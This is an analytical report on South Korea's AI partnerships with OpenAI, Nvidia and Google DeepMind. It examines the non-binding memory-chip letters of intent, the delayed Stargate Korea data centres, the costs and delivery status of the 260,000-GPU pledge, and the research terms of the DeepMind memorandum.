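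That split affects whether the plan was feasible. SK Group noted that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the entire industry's HBM capacity at the time. If OpenAI wanted only HBM, the industry would have had to more than triple its output to serve both OpenAI and its existing customers. A mixture of HBM and ordinary DRAM would be easier to supply and would suit data centres better, since they need both.

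Even a mixture would have taken most of what Samsung and SK hynix made in 2025. The two companies could not have supplied that much without abandoning Nvidia and the phone and computer makers, so the plan depended on new factories, most of which will not open before 2028. The figure makes sense only as an upper limit on what OpenAI could buy at the end of the decade.

Some of this memory would also reach OpenAI indirectly. The company that designs or sells an AI processor normally buys its HBM, so OpenAI gets much of its HBM inside finished Nvidia products. SK Group wrote that SK hynix would support OpenAI's strategy for obtaining GPUs, which suggests this kind of arrangement. Since then, OpenAI has also begun designing processors with Broadcom, and those need HBM too. The companies have not explained whether a wafer that SK hynix sells to Nvidia would count towards the 900,000 if the finished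 processor ends up in a Stargate data centre.

### No binding order

OpenAI presented the 900,000 figure as a production target for Samsung and SK hynix, while the two chip makers presented it as OpenAI's projected demand. None of them called it an order. Their announcements gave no price, minimum quantity or delivery date, and SK Group said the parties would settle volumes in later talks. A year later, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the figure as a production target and "not a binding order". The published terms did not require OpenAI to buy anything or the chip makers to sell it anything.

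Investors nevertheless treated the letters as valuable. SK hynix shares rose 12% to their highest price in more than two decades, and Samsung's rose by as much as 4.7%, according to The Edge Singapore. The two companies' combined market value rose by more than $30 billion in a day, according to 凤凰网. The presidential office welcomed the chance for Korean chip makers to secure "early demand", although the letters guarantee very little because they set no minimum quantity.

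In October 2025, Samsung and SK hynix clearly risked building factories to supply OpenAI, only for OpenAI to be unable to pay. In *OpenAI's South Korean partnerships raise questions over spending sustainability*, Tsai and Wang pointed to OpenAI's operating losses of $7.8 billion.

By the autumn of 2026 the shortage had moved much of the risk to OpenAI. Jie reports that Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. SK hynix regarded its production through 2029 as effectively taken, counting volumes still under negotiation with customers. Its head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027, partly because expensive HBM4 would make up more of the output.

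A firm contract at 2025 prices would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI during the shortage. Its letters of intent gave it good relations with both suppliers, but no fixed price and no guaranteed share of their output. Samsung and SK hynix could still charge the new prices, an advantage that came from the shortage rather than the letters.

### The delayed data centres

Ryu Jemyung, a vice-minister of science, met OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, in Seoul on 23 October 2025 for follow-up talks on data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT Discusses AI Data Center*. In February 2026 the same newspaper reported, in *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*, that construction would begin in March and that OpenAI would use processors located in Korea. South Jeolla Province was already listing a 20-megawatt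 "Global AI Data Center", presumably the project with SK, among its 2025 successes (Smart City Korea, 2026).

Six months after the planned start, OpenAI had no progress to announce. At a press conference on 9 September 2026 for the first anniversary of OpenAI's Korean office, its head, Harrison Kim, said the project, which the partners call Stargate Korea, was taking much longer than expected (안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*). He said AI had developed so fast that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined in October 2025, and the partners were still adjusting the plan. He hoped to have good news soon.

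Unnamed sources gave a different reason. ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), relaying Korean media and the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reports that the companies had paused the project because they could not find a site with enough power and water. SK said there had been no progress since it signed the letter. OpenAI said only that the project was under discussion. The report is not fully reliable, since it places both data centres in the south-west and omits Pohang, but SK's statement is hard to reconcile with a March groundbreaking at its own site.

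The two explanations fit together if OpenAI now wants a data centre much larger than 20 megawatts. Many places can supply 20 megawatts, but a data centre of several hundred megawatts needs a major grid connection and, with most cooling systems, a lot of water. Harrison Kim did not say how the design had changed, so OpenAI may instead have wanted different equipment on the same scale. Either way, "paused" seems a fair description of the construction, even though the talks continued.

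OpenAI was still seeking computing capacity in Asia. In the same month as Harrison Kim's press conference, the Australian company Firmus announced a multi-year agreement to provide OpenAI with capacity in Malaysia, where OpenAI will be the main customer of two data centres. Firmus already had seven projects running or under construction in the region. Renting from a developer that already has sites is simpler than forming joint ventures with two Korean groups and finding land for them.

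OpenAI may similarly end up renting computing capacity in Korea. Harrison Kim said the company was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about running its models on machines inside the country, a service OpenAI calls "inference residency". He also expected Korean cloud companies to host OpenAI's models one day. Renting would let OpenAI serve Korean customers who want their data kept in the country, even if no Stargate data centre were built in Pohang or South Jeolla. Those regions would then lose the investment Kim Yong-beom had negotiated for them, unless OpenAI rented from operators there.

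### ChatGPT and processors at Samsung

OpenAI has made more visible progress in Korea with sales than with data centres. The number of ChatGPT Enterprise users at Korean companies and institutions rose about 28-fold in the year to the end of August 2026, according to Yang's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. OpenAI gave no absolute number, so the increase may have started from a small base. Harrison Kim called Samsung Electronics one of the largest users of ChatGPT in the world, but Samsung would not confirm this.

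In June 2026 Samsung said that staff in its phone, television and appliance division could use Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as well as ChatGPT. The October 2025 agreements may have given OpenAI an early start in Korean offices, but Samsung is not relying on it alone.

Harrison Kim told the September press conference that OpenAI and Samsung had made some of their best progress in joint production and research on OpenAI's next chips, which suggested closer work on processors. Such work would matter to Samsung, which makes processors as well as memory but is far behind the Taiwanese company TSMC in that business. The next day, OpenAI Korea said that Harrison Kim had been referring to the existing relationship, including the letter of intent, and that it had "nothing new to announce on this front". OpenAI had already chosen TSMC to make Jalapeño, the first processor it designed with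 Broadcom.

### Altman's return

According to Jie, Altman faced a shortage of memory chips and needed to raise billions for new infrastructure when he returned to Korea on the evening of 30 October 2026. Two days earlier, he had said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM was in personal computers, and predicted that each memory maker would earn something like $100 billion a year in free cash flow. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* also notes that in September OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked the computing capacity.

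Altman's October visit had a narrower purpose than the one he had put off in June. On the earlier trip he had also planned to meet Naver and Kakao, which runs a messaging service, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to visit Korea for talks with major tech firms* (2026). Accounts of the October trip mention only Samsung and SK, the two groups that make memory chips.

Samsung described its session with Altman as part of an AI training course for senior managers, including Jun Young-hyun, the head of its chip division. Altman told them that using AI was no longer enough to keep a company ahead of its competitors, and handed out keypads for controlling OpenAI's coding program. Lee Jae-yong did not attend (刘, 2026, *从韩国三星、SK到阿布扎比，奥尔特曼亚洲行释放什么信号？*), although he had visited Altman at OpenAI's headquarters in July.

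Altman then had lunch in Seoul with Chey and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom, the two SK companies that had signed with OpenAI a year earlier. Neither side disclosed what they discussed, and SK hynix would not confirm the meeting to CNBC.

Neither Samsung nor SK announced any new agreement. 박 (2026), in *최태원·올트먼 서울서 회동···SK·오픈AI 후속 협력 주목*, wrote that day that observers were waiting to see whether the HBM contract and the data centre investment would take concrete form, so neither had in the thirteen months since the first signing. The best sign of progress comes from 刘, who relays a report, without naming its source, that OpenAI's Stargate staff had come to Korea before Altman and held several meetings on contract sizes and supply terms. If so, the two sides had at least begun to discuss what the letters of intent left open.

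Altman went on to Abu Dhabi, where local institutions signed four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November, covering energy, public services, investment and the sale of AI tools. These agreements also had no disclosed sums or minimum purchases, but they mainly concern the use of OpenAI's products, which it can supply to as many customers as its computing capacity allows. By contrast, OpenAI wants a share of the fixed amount of memory that Samsung and SK hynix can supply, and they cannot sell Nvidia or Google any wafers they promise to OpenAI.

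The talks about money are even less clear. 刘 reports that OpenAI was adjusting the target for its next funding round, and that people in the industry suspected Altman of asking the Korean groups to share infrastructure costs. Neither side confirmed this. Such a request would fit Kim Yong-beom's offer in October 2025 to help finance Stargate, but the Korean companies have less reason to agree than they had then. Suppliers usually lend to or invest in their customers when sales are hard to find, but SK hynix was already turning away half of what its customers wanted.

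Samsung or SK might still pay for something that outlasts the shortage, such as a contract that obliges OpenAI to keep buying after the new factories open in 2028. OpenAI would get memory sooner, and the chip makers would have some protection if prices collapsed. But the Korean companies would depend on OpenAI as both a customer and an investment, and could lose their orders and their money at the same time if investors lost confidence in it.

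## Nvidia: 260,000 processors and their uses

Altman came to Seoul to secure Korean memory chips. Nvidia needs those chips too, but its best-known agreement with Korea is to sell processors to the country. On 31 October 2025 Lee met Huang and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver in Gyeongju, where South Korea was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to The Asia Business Daily (2025), Lee's office then announced that Nvidia would supply more than 260,000 of its latest GPUs to the Korean government and the four companies.

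### The five buyers

The press release that NVIDIA (2025) published that day gives a number and a purpose for each buyer.

| Buyer | GPUs | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | Computing for start-ups, universities, research institutes and developers of Korean AI models |
| Samsung | 50,000 | Chip production, AI in Samsung's products, home robots |
| SK | 50,000 | Chip research and production, a cloud service for manufacturers and robot developers |
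| Hyundai | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, automated factories, robots |
| Naver | 60,000 | AI services for companies, physical AI, models for industries such as shipbuilding |

Samsung and SK plan to build digital twins, which are computer simulations of a factory, so that engineers can test changes before making them on the production line. Samsung also wants GPUs for lithography, the step that projects circuit patterns onto silicon. Light blurs at such small sizes, so engineers calculate a distorted pattern that comes out right after the blurring, which takes a lot of computing. Hyundai would use its GPUs to train the models that control cars and robots.

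The total of 260,000 gives only a rough idea of how much computing power Korea would get, because it counts very different products equally. Naver's 60,000 processors include the RTX PRO 6000, a card for graphics and simulation that has no HBM and costs a fraction of what Nvidia's main AI processors do. SK Telecom plans to rent out the same card.

The commitment is also loose. Nvidia's press release puts the government's share at "over 50,000" GPUs in the summary but "up to 50,000" in the body, to be installed over several years. SK is designing a data centre that "can host" its share. The release ends with the standard warning that forward-looking statements are not guarantees.

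A year later Choi Hyung-du, an opposition member of parliament, asked the science ministry what the 260,000 figure was based on. The ministry replied that the companies' 210,000 GPUs, 81% of the total, reflected plans each company had announced for itself, 한 (2026) reports in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. None of the four companies had signed an agreement with the state or given it a firm commitment. The other 50,000 were the government's own, and Lee had already promised at least that many as a presidential candidate, months before he met Huang.

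### Who pays, and how much

Nvidia is selling all of these GPUs to Korea. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver have to pay for theirs, and the government pays for its share out of the national budget. The government gives this money to Korean cloud companies, which order the GPUs, install and run them in their own data centres, and provide the service.

These companies also keep some of the GPUs for their own business. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and a smaller firm, Elice Group, to buy 9,704 GPUs. According to *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행* (김, 2026), 6,376 of them are for public use. The companies may rent out the other 3,328 or use them for their own models. About a third of that year's purchase is thus a subsidy to the cloud industry, although the ministry counts all of it towards the state's 50,000.

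The government's purchases are the best guide to what 260,000 GPUs would cost. The figures for the first two years come from *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026). 한 reports the 2027 figure, which is the government's budget proposal.

| Budget year | GPUs | Cost (won) | Cost per GPU (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 13,000 | 1.5 trillion | 115 million |
| 2026 | 9,704 | 2.08 trillion | 214 million |
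| 2027 (proposed) | 10,000 | 3.85 trillion | 385 million |

At the 2025 and 2026 prices, 260,000 GPUs would cost 30 trillion to 56 trillion won, including servers and installation, or about $21 billion to $40 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar. Naver's cheaper cards would lower the total. Waiting until 2027 would raise the cost of the same number of GPUs to 100 trillion won at that year's price.

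The price per GPU has more than tripled in two years, mostly because newer GPUs are more powerful. The 2025 purchase consisted of H200s and B200s. The 2026 purchase is mostly B300s, which are stronger than B200s but belong to the same Nvidia generation, Blackwell. The 2027 money is for the next generation, Vera Rubin, which trains models up to six times as fast as Blackwell, according to *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026). More expensive memory and storage also raised the cost of the 2026 purchase, so some of the extra money goes back to Samsung and SK hynix.

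The one other sum in Nvidia's press release is an investment of about $3 billion in physical AI by Hyundai, Nvidia and the government, with no breakdown of their shares. The money is also meant to pay for two research centres and several regional data centres. Even if all of it went on Hyundai's 50,000 GPUs, that would be $60,000 (84 million won) each, less than the government paid per GPU in 2025. At that price, Hyundai would have to find more money or buy fewer GPUs.

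### What priority was worth

Nvidia's promise to sell GPUs to South Korea was valuable even at full price, because in 2025 the company could not make enough for everyone who wanted them. TSMC manufactures the processors, which then have to be joined to HBM in a delicate packaging step. The supply of processors, memory or packaging can each limit how many GPUs Nvidia sells in a year. When orders exceed output, Nvidia has to decide which customers wait, and the big American cloud companies order on a scale that a Korean university or start-up cannot match.

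Priority therefore meant getting GPUs sooner. This mattered because Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a GPU that arrives a year late is already out of date. Korean researchers without GPUs also had a reason to leave, as Ha had complained.

Nvidia gave up very little by making the promise, because it would have sold the GPUs to somebody anyway. New customers in Korea also make it less dependent on a few American companies that are designing their own processors. That day, Huang also told reporters in Gyeongju that he hoped to sell Blackwell chips to China one day if Trump allowed it, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

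Korea seems to have received fairly early access to Vera Rubin. The first 2,016 of these GPUs were due in December 2026 and February 2027, about a year after Huang showed the processor in Las Vegas. But early access is less useful if a buyer isn't ready to install the GPUs. When the ministry was planning its 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in July 2026, people in the industry told 최 that Korean data centres were short of floor space and would struggle to take so many within a year.

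### Power for 260,000 GPUs

A B200 draws up to about 1 kilowatt. A server with eight of them draws up to about 14 kilowatts, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans, so each GPU accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 30% in a modern data centre, for a total of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, or about 600 megawatts for 260,000 GPUs.

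Scaling up from the government's own computing centre gives a similar estimate. The National AI Computing Center will have a 40-megawatt grid connection for 15,000 AI processors, according to 한 (2026), in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. That is 2.7 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, or about 690 megawatts for 260,000. The higher figure probably allows for some spare capacity and for newer processors, which draw more power than a B200.

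Korea would therefore need 600 to 700 megawatts, roughly two thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor and 15 to 17 times the capacity of the government's centre. Running at full load all year, the GPUs would use about 1% of the country's electricity. The national grid can supply that, but finding sites with a large enough connection is harder. OpenAI's partners reportedly could not find one for a much smaller project.

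### What has arrived

In October 2026 the ministry reported that it had "secured" 35,000 of the government's 50,000 GPUs, but it was counting contracts and orders, including GPUs that had not arrived. It had also converted the newest models into the equivalent number of B200s. The actual number of GPUs was about 32,000, and 한 gives their state in early October:

| Purchase | GPUs | State |
|---|---|---|
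| 2025 extra budget | 13,100 | In service |
| Sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 | Being installed |
| 2026 budget, arrived | 2,608 | Being installed |
| 2026 budget, still to come | 7,096 | Due between October 2026 and February 2027 |

The GPUs in service a year after Gyeongju came to about 5% of the 260,000. The 2025 extra budget funded them, and Nvidia's press release already described them as the first step, so they were not a result of the meeting. The national total must be higher, since the four companies have also bought their own GPUs. The ministry gave parliament no yearly figures for the companies, saying they had either not decided on the numbers or regarded them as trade secrets.

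The companies' schedules are vague as well. SK Telecom told the ministry that it would start service in stages from 2029. Samsung would install its GPUs over several years, and Hyundai had yet to work out a detailed plan. The ministry has a completion date, 2028, only for its own 50,000 GPUs.

In November the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it was buying directly and would receive the other 14,000 by early 2027, according to *젠슨 황 사임에도 韓 GPU 26만장 공급 유지…정부 점검회의서 재확인* (박, 2026). The 21,000 are probably the 13,100 in service plus the supercomputer's 8,500. If so, the count fell after October only because the ministry stopped including GPUs it had ordered but not yet received.

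The government has paid for GPUs well before their delivery. It advanced the three cloud companies about 1.04 trillion won in July 2026, half the value of their contracts. By 8 October they had received 27% of the GPUs, and Samsung SDS had received none. The ministry planned to pay the other half by the end of the year, although some of the GPUs were not due until February.

#### Who uses the public share

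The 13,100 GPUs in service run in the data centres of Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 10,104 of them are for public use, across 215 projects in companies, universities, research institutes and ministries. Companies and researchers received the first of these in February 2026, national AI projects followed in April, and the teams developing Korean foundation models (large general models that other AI products build on) received theirs in August.

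Telecompaper's headline, based on a usage rate of 51.8% in September, overstates the problem. 한 gives almost the same figure, 51.5%, as a monthly average of how heavily the GPUs were used. GPUs sit idle while researchers prepare data, fix errors or wait for the next experiment, and the ministry said even experienced users reach only 50–60%. The average had been 26.8% in March, so the users were learning quickly.

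The slow start is a more serious criticism. In its first purchase, the government took about six months to go from signing contracts to allocating the GPUs, and usage took another five months to reach 50%. The total delay was nearly a year, and Nvidia replaces its products about once a year. The foundation-model teams had left 2,232 GPUs unused before August, and the ministry lent these to other companies and researchers.

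The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which manages the programme for the ministry, has since tightened the rules. It will ask applicants whether they have training data and staff ready. Teams that use less than 20% of their project's GPU capacity for two months in a row will have to explain why and may lose the GPUs, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026).

NIPA also announced that 16,832 GPUs would be available for public use in 2027. More than 10,000 of those were already in service, so the new supply is about 6,400, the public part of the 2026 purchase. B300 service is to start in January and Vera Rubin service in March and June. NIPA is lending 480 B300s free of charge from 30 October to 11 December 2026 (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진"*). Small companies, universities and research institutes can each borrow 8 to 32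 GPUs, enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a leading one.

### The National AI Computing Center

The government plans to obtain the last 15,000 of its 50,000 GPUs through the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, a rural county in the far south-west. Work began on 3 August 2026, and the centre is due to open at the end of 2028. Its 40-megawatt capacity is twice the initial capacity of the data centre OpenAI and SK planned in the same region.

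A new company, KOACC, will build and run the centre. The science ministry, a state investment fund and a group of companies led by Samsung SDS set up KOACC in June. Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder, and its partners include Naver Cloud, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the telephone company KT. The group was the only bidder. Bae said at the groundbreaking that people had worried about the low profits of AI data centres when the ministry first advertised the project, but that the mood had since completely changed.

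The centre will rent computing power to start-ups, universities and research institutes, with discounts for those that could not otherwise afford it. To avoid making them wait until 2028, KOACC will offer some capacity from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

The ministry counts the centre's 15,000 processors towards the 50,000 GPUs from Nvidia, but some of the 15,000 will be Korean. The plan calls for a mixture of GPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), which Korean companies design for AI. The centre will also have an area where those companies can test new designs and then offer them to paying customers. Every Korean NPU in the centre would reduce Nvidia's share of the 50,000. That fits the government's wish for AI it can control, but it makes the figure of 50,000 Nvidia GPUs less exact.

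Cost may push the centre in the same direction. It has a little over 2.5 trillion won for the building and the processors together, but 15,000 GPUs alone would cost 3.2 trillion won at the price the government paid per GPU in 2026. KOACC will have to raise more money, buy fewer or older GPUs, or fill part of the space with cheaper Korean processors.

### Huang's visit in June 2026

Huang returned to Seoul in early June 2026. On 8 June he met the heads of SK, LG, Hyundai and Naver, and in the evening he attended a reception for Nvidia's Korean partners. He predicted that hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue would flow into South Korea over the next five years, according to Digital Today.

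Bae, who had met Huang privately before the reception, told reporters that Korea would be first in line for Vera Rubin and that the supply of the 260,000 GPUs would continue without interruption. He also said that Huang thought Korea might get better prices than other countries. The 2027 budget of 385 million won per GPU doesn't seem low, but it can't be judged without knowing what others pay. Nvidia was considering a Korean edition of its developer conference, GTC, and had begun hiring for the research centre it had promised Hyundai and the government in October.

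#### Data centres by the gigawatt

SK Telecom made the largest promise of the visit. It plans to build a "gigawatt-scale AI Cloud in Korea" with Nvidia (quoted in Digital Journal's *Nvidia unveils AI infrastructure deals in South Korea*, 2026). The design will follow DSX, Nvidia's data centre blueprint, which covers the building, cooling, processors and software.

Park (2026), in *Dream factory*, writes that SK Telecom plans to build the gigawatt-scale cloud by 2027, while Digital Today reports a plan for up to 5 gigawatts, with the first part in operation in 2027. Digital Today's account is more believable, because the government needs more than two years to build a 40-megawatt centre. Five gigawatts could power nearly two million GPUs, about seven times the number in the Gyeongju announcement.

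SK Telecom told the ministry later in the year that service for its share of the 260,000 processors would start in 2029, which is hard to reconcile with even a partial start in 2027. The company may have been describing two separate projects, or the schedule may have slipped within months.

According to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026), Naver will start with 55 megawatts at its data centre in Sejong, a city south of Seoul, in 2027. It will expand to 200 megawatts by 2028 and hopes to reach a gigawatt eventually. Nam (2026), in *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean firms during CEO's Seoul swing*, describes the 200 megawatts as overseas capacity, but Tech Times and Digital Today both report that the expansion is centred on Sejong.

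These steps fit the 60,000 GPUs that Naver agreed to take. At 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, 55 megawatts would run about 20,000. All 60,000 would need about 160 megawatts, which Naver would have in 2028 if it keeps to its plan. Nvidia has also bought a stake in Naver, so it could lose money if the plan fails. For these reasons, Naver's plan is the most credible of the four companies' plans.

#### Robots and vehicles

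In June LG, which was not among the buyers in Gyeongju, agreed to work with Nvidia on robots, cars and data centres. The two companies will develop general-purpose robot models from GR00T, Nvidia's basic AI model for humanoid robots, and design robots that other manufacturers can copy. LG will combine Nvidia's system for self-driving cars with its own screens and entertainment systems. It will also build a DSX data centre and work on liquid cooling for AI servers. Cooling equipment could become a good business for LG, because each new generation of GPUs gives off more heat.

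Hyundai's talks covered robots and self-driving cars that it was already developing with Nvidia. Chung also invited Huang to join a 9 trillion won project to turn Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the west coast, into an "AI valley" for robotics. Huang made no commitment in his reply, saying he would gladly build there as long as the barbecue was good.

The reception also included smaller robot makers and Doosan Robotics, a subsidiary of the industrial group Doosan that makes robot arms. Ryu Jung-hee, who runs the start-up RealWorld, said at the event that physical AI needs parts, sensors, robots, factories and data from human workers, and that Korea was the only country outside China with all of them. He thought Nvidia knew this and was trying to get in first. Ryu's company stands to gain from that view, and Japan and Germany would dispute it, but it explains why Nvidia courts robot makers as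 well as companies that buy tens of thousands of GPUs. A manufacturer that has built its robots on GR00T will find it harder to switch suppliers.

#### Start-ups ask to be let in

Nearly all of the 260,000 GPUs are for large companies or will pass through them. Kim Jae-won, the head of Elice Group, came to the reception to ask to join Nvidia's partnership programme for cloud companies. He said the programme had favoured large firms and that Nvidia should open it to start-ups. That same day, the science ministry had picked Elice, a smaller company, to install 2,560 B300s, a quarter of the government's purchase.

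Huang responded to the start-ups mainly by seeking money for them. He called on the venture capital investors in the room by name to invest, and reportedly told Bae that the companies needed government funding too. Kim Sung-hoon of Upstage, which develops Korean language models, summed up the meeting in one word, "investment". Start-ups need money, but AI start-ups spend much of what they raise on computing, so Nvidia would also benefit.

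Park reports that experts warned against being too optimistic about the June agreements. The ministry's answers to parliament four months later support that caution. Hyundai still had no detailed plan for its 50,000 GPUs, and SK Telecom's had been delayed until the end of the decade. The agreements specify which technology the Korean companies will use in much more detail than how much of it they must buy.

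### After Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and left its board on 12 November 2026, after a controversy about his private life. Nvidia announced that the resignation took effect immediately, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The Korean government had dealt with Huang in person for a year, and the science ministry called in Nvidia's Korean office the next morning.

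*과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"* (안, 2026) reports that Nvidia Korea told the ministry the company, not one person, had committed to the 260,000 GPUs. Both sides agreed to continue their other projects, including a technical link between Korean AI processors and Nvidia's systems. In late November it was still unclear whether Huang would return. NIPA's head, Park Yun-kyu, said Nvidia had assured him that purchases from the 2026 and 2027 budgets would go ahead either way.

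Elon Musk, whose companies buy many GPUs, was less confident about Nvidia's business in general. He wrote that many of its supply deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that Nvidia would lose some of them (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*). He meant mainly deals with Nvidia's suppliers, but he described his own purchases similarly, with the paperwork following later.

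The government's GPUs are fairly safe from a change of chief executive at Nvidia, because Korean cloud companies have ordered them under contracts for which the state has already paid half. A new chief executive could drop vaguer promises, such as priority access to Vera Rubin, a better price and the Korean GTC, without breaking a contract. The companies' 210,000 GPUs depend less on who runs Nvidia than on whether Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver still want to pay for them, since Nvidia has every reason to sell.

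## Google DeepMind: research access and a campus in Seoul

Google DeepMind's agreement with South Korea offers Korean scientists help using AI for research, and a place in Seoul to work with Google's staff. It does not cover memory chips or processors. Because no orders or advance payments back it, its value depends almost entirely on how much effort Google puts in after the signing.

### Three days in April

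Demis Hassabis visited Seoul from 27 to 29 April 2026, ten years after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean Go master Lee Se-dol four games to one. According to *Google to open AI campus in Korea* (Yi, 2026), he met President Lee on the first day and gave him a Go board signed by Hassabis and Lee Se-dol. Hassabis then signed a memorandum of understanding with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at the Four Seasons Hotel, where the match had taken place.

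Hassabis spent the second day with the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai and LG. On the third day, Google DeepMind held a closed roundtable with 17 companies, including Kakao and GS Retail. Hassabis also played a commemorative game against the Go player Shin Jin-seo that day. Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) contrasts this programme with his 2016 trip, when he left after the AlphaGo match without any other public engagements.

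Hassabis and President Lee discussed jobs as well as research. Lee asked whether AI made a basic income more necessary, according to MLex's *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis predicted at the signing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive within five years. Lee also asked DeepMind to become a core partner in a "Global AI Hub" his government wants to set up in Korea to work on problems facing humanity. The ministry and DeepMind agreed only to keep discussing the hub.

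The meetings with the four industrial groups produced no announced contracts. Hassabis said he hoped to "instigate new joint projects" with Samsung, SK hynix, LG and Hyundai's robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to the Reuters report *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, 2026). Google already did a good deal of business with the groups. Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026) notes that Samsung's Galaxy phones have come with Gemini since 2024, and that Google's sister company Waymo is due to receive 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars for its robotaxi service.

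Google also designs its own AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which, like Nvidia's GPUs, needs HBM. Google therefore competes with Nvidia for the output of SK hynix and Samsung, which gave Hassabis a commercial reason to meet both suppliers. But the memorandum does not mention chips, even though they were the presidential office's best argument for Korea's value.

Google's most visible success with Samsung since then has been a deal to sell it Gemini for staff to use at work. Ruth Sun, head of Google Cloud in Korea, said in July 2026 that the deal was the result of many discussions, iNews24 reported. Samsung could have bought the service without any agreement between Google and the South Korean government.

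### What Google has committed to

The memorandum covers joint research in science and technology, the training of AI talent, and the responsible use of AI. A joint working group is to meet by video every quarter and in person once a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'* (2026). On that schedule, the group should have met at least twice by December 2026. The ministry and Google have announced no budget, number of joint projects, or penalty for inaction.

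Google's wording was more cautious than that of the Korean officials. The table compares the main items in Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) by how firm each one is.

| Subject | Google's wording | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI campus in Seoul | Google "will establish" it | A commitment; Kim Yong-beom said it would open in 2026 |
| Research with Seoul National University, KAIST and three state biology hubs | Google will "begin by exploring collaborations" | An intention |
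| The ministry's AI Scientist Project | Google "look[s] forward to" joint exploration and technical advice | An intention |
| Forecasts of extreme weather and renewable power | Google "will explore" collaborations | An intention |
| Internships for Korean students | Google is "exploring" opportunities | An intention, with no number |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Google "will collaborate" on research and best practices | A commitment without a stated task |
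| Engineers sent from abroad | Not mentioned | Known only from Kim Yong-beom's account of the talks |

The campus is the only item that an outsider could easily check. "Exploring a collaboration", for example, could mean as little as one video call between DeepMind and KAIST.

"Access" is also vague. Hassabis said the research part would work through "model sharing", and Google promises access to its most advanced scientific models through the campus. A laboratory could send its data to Google's servers and get answers back, a service Google can end or start charging for at any time, or it could receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run the model on its own computers. The second arrangement gives a country more control and suits confidential data, such as patient records or chip designs. Google did not specify in its announcement which arrangement Korean laboratories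 would get, or at what price.

The talent part offers little. Google mentions 50,000 scholarships for its basic AI course, but it had already provided those. Students would gain more from internships, where they would see how a leading laboratory organises large experiments. But internships may also lead to job offers from London or California, and about one in six AI specialists who have worked in Korea already works abroad. The Korean government would gain more from internships at the Seoul campus, or from jobs there afterwards, than from sending its best graduates to DeepMind's head office.

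### K-Moonshot

The research part is meant to serve K-Moonshot, a programme by the science ministry (과학기술정보통신부) to speed up research with AI. In February 2026, the ministry's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) set goals of doubling Korea's research productivity by 2030 and completing 12 national missions in eight fields by 2035. The missions include creating ten "blockbuster" drugs with AI and building a demonstration fusion reactor.

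The ministry measures productivity by Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of papers. That share was 4.1% in 2023, and the target for 2030 is 8.2%, which would put Korea about fifth in the world. Korea can raise its share only by improving faster than other countries. DeepMind offers much the same systems to scientists elsewhere, so the systems could improve Korean research without raising the figure. Korea would have to use them sooner or more skilfully than its competitors, or combine them with data that others lack.

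However, the ministry's strategy lists scarce and scattered data among the country's main obstacles, and a foreign company's model cannot fix that. Ministers adopted a detailed roadmap in September 2026, and in November the science ministry promised to standardise and open up research data and supply more computing power, according to 송 (2026), in *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”*. This work may determine how useful DeepMind's systems are.

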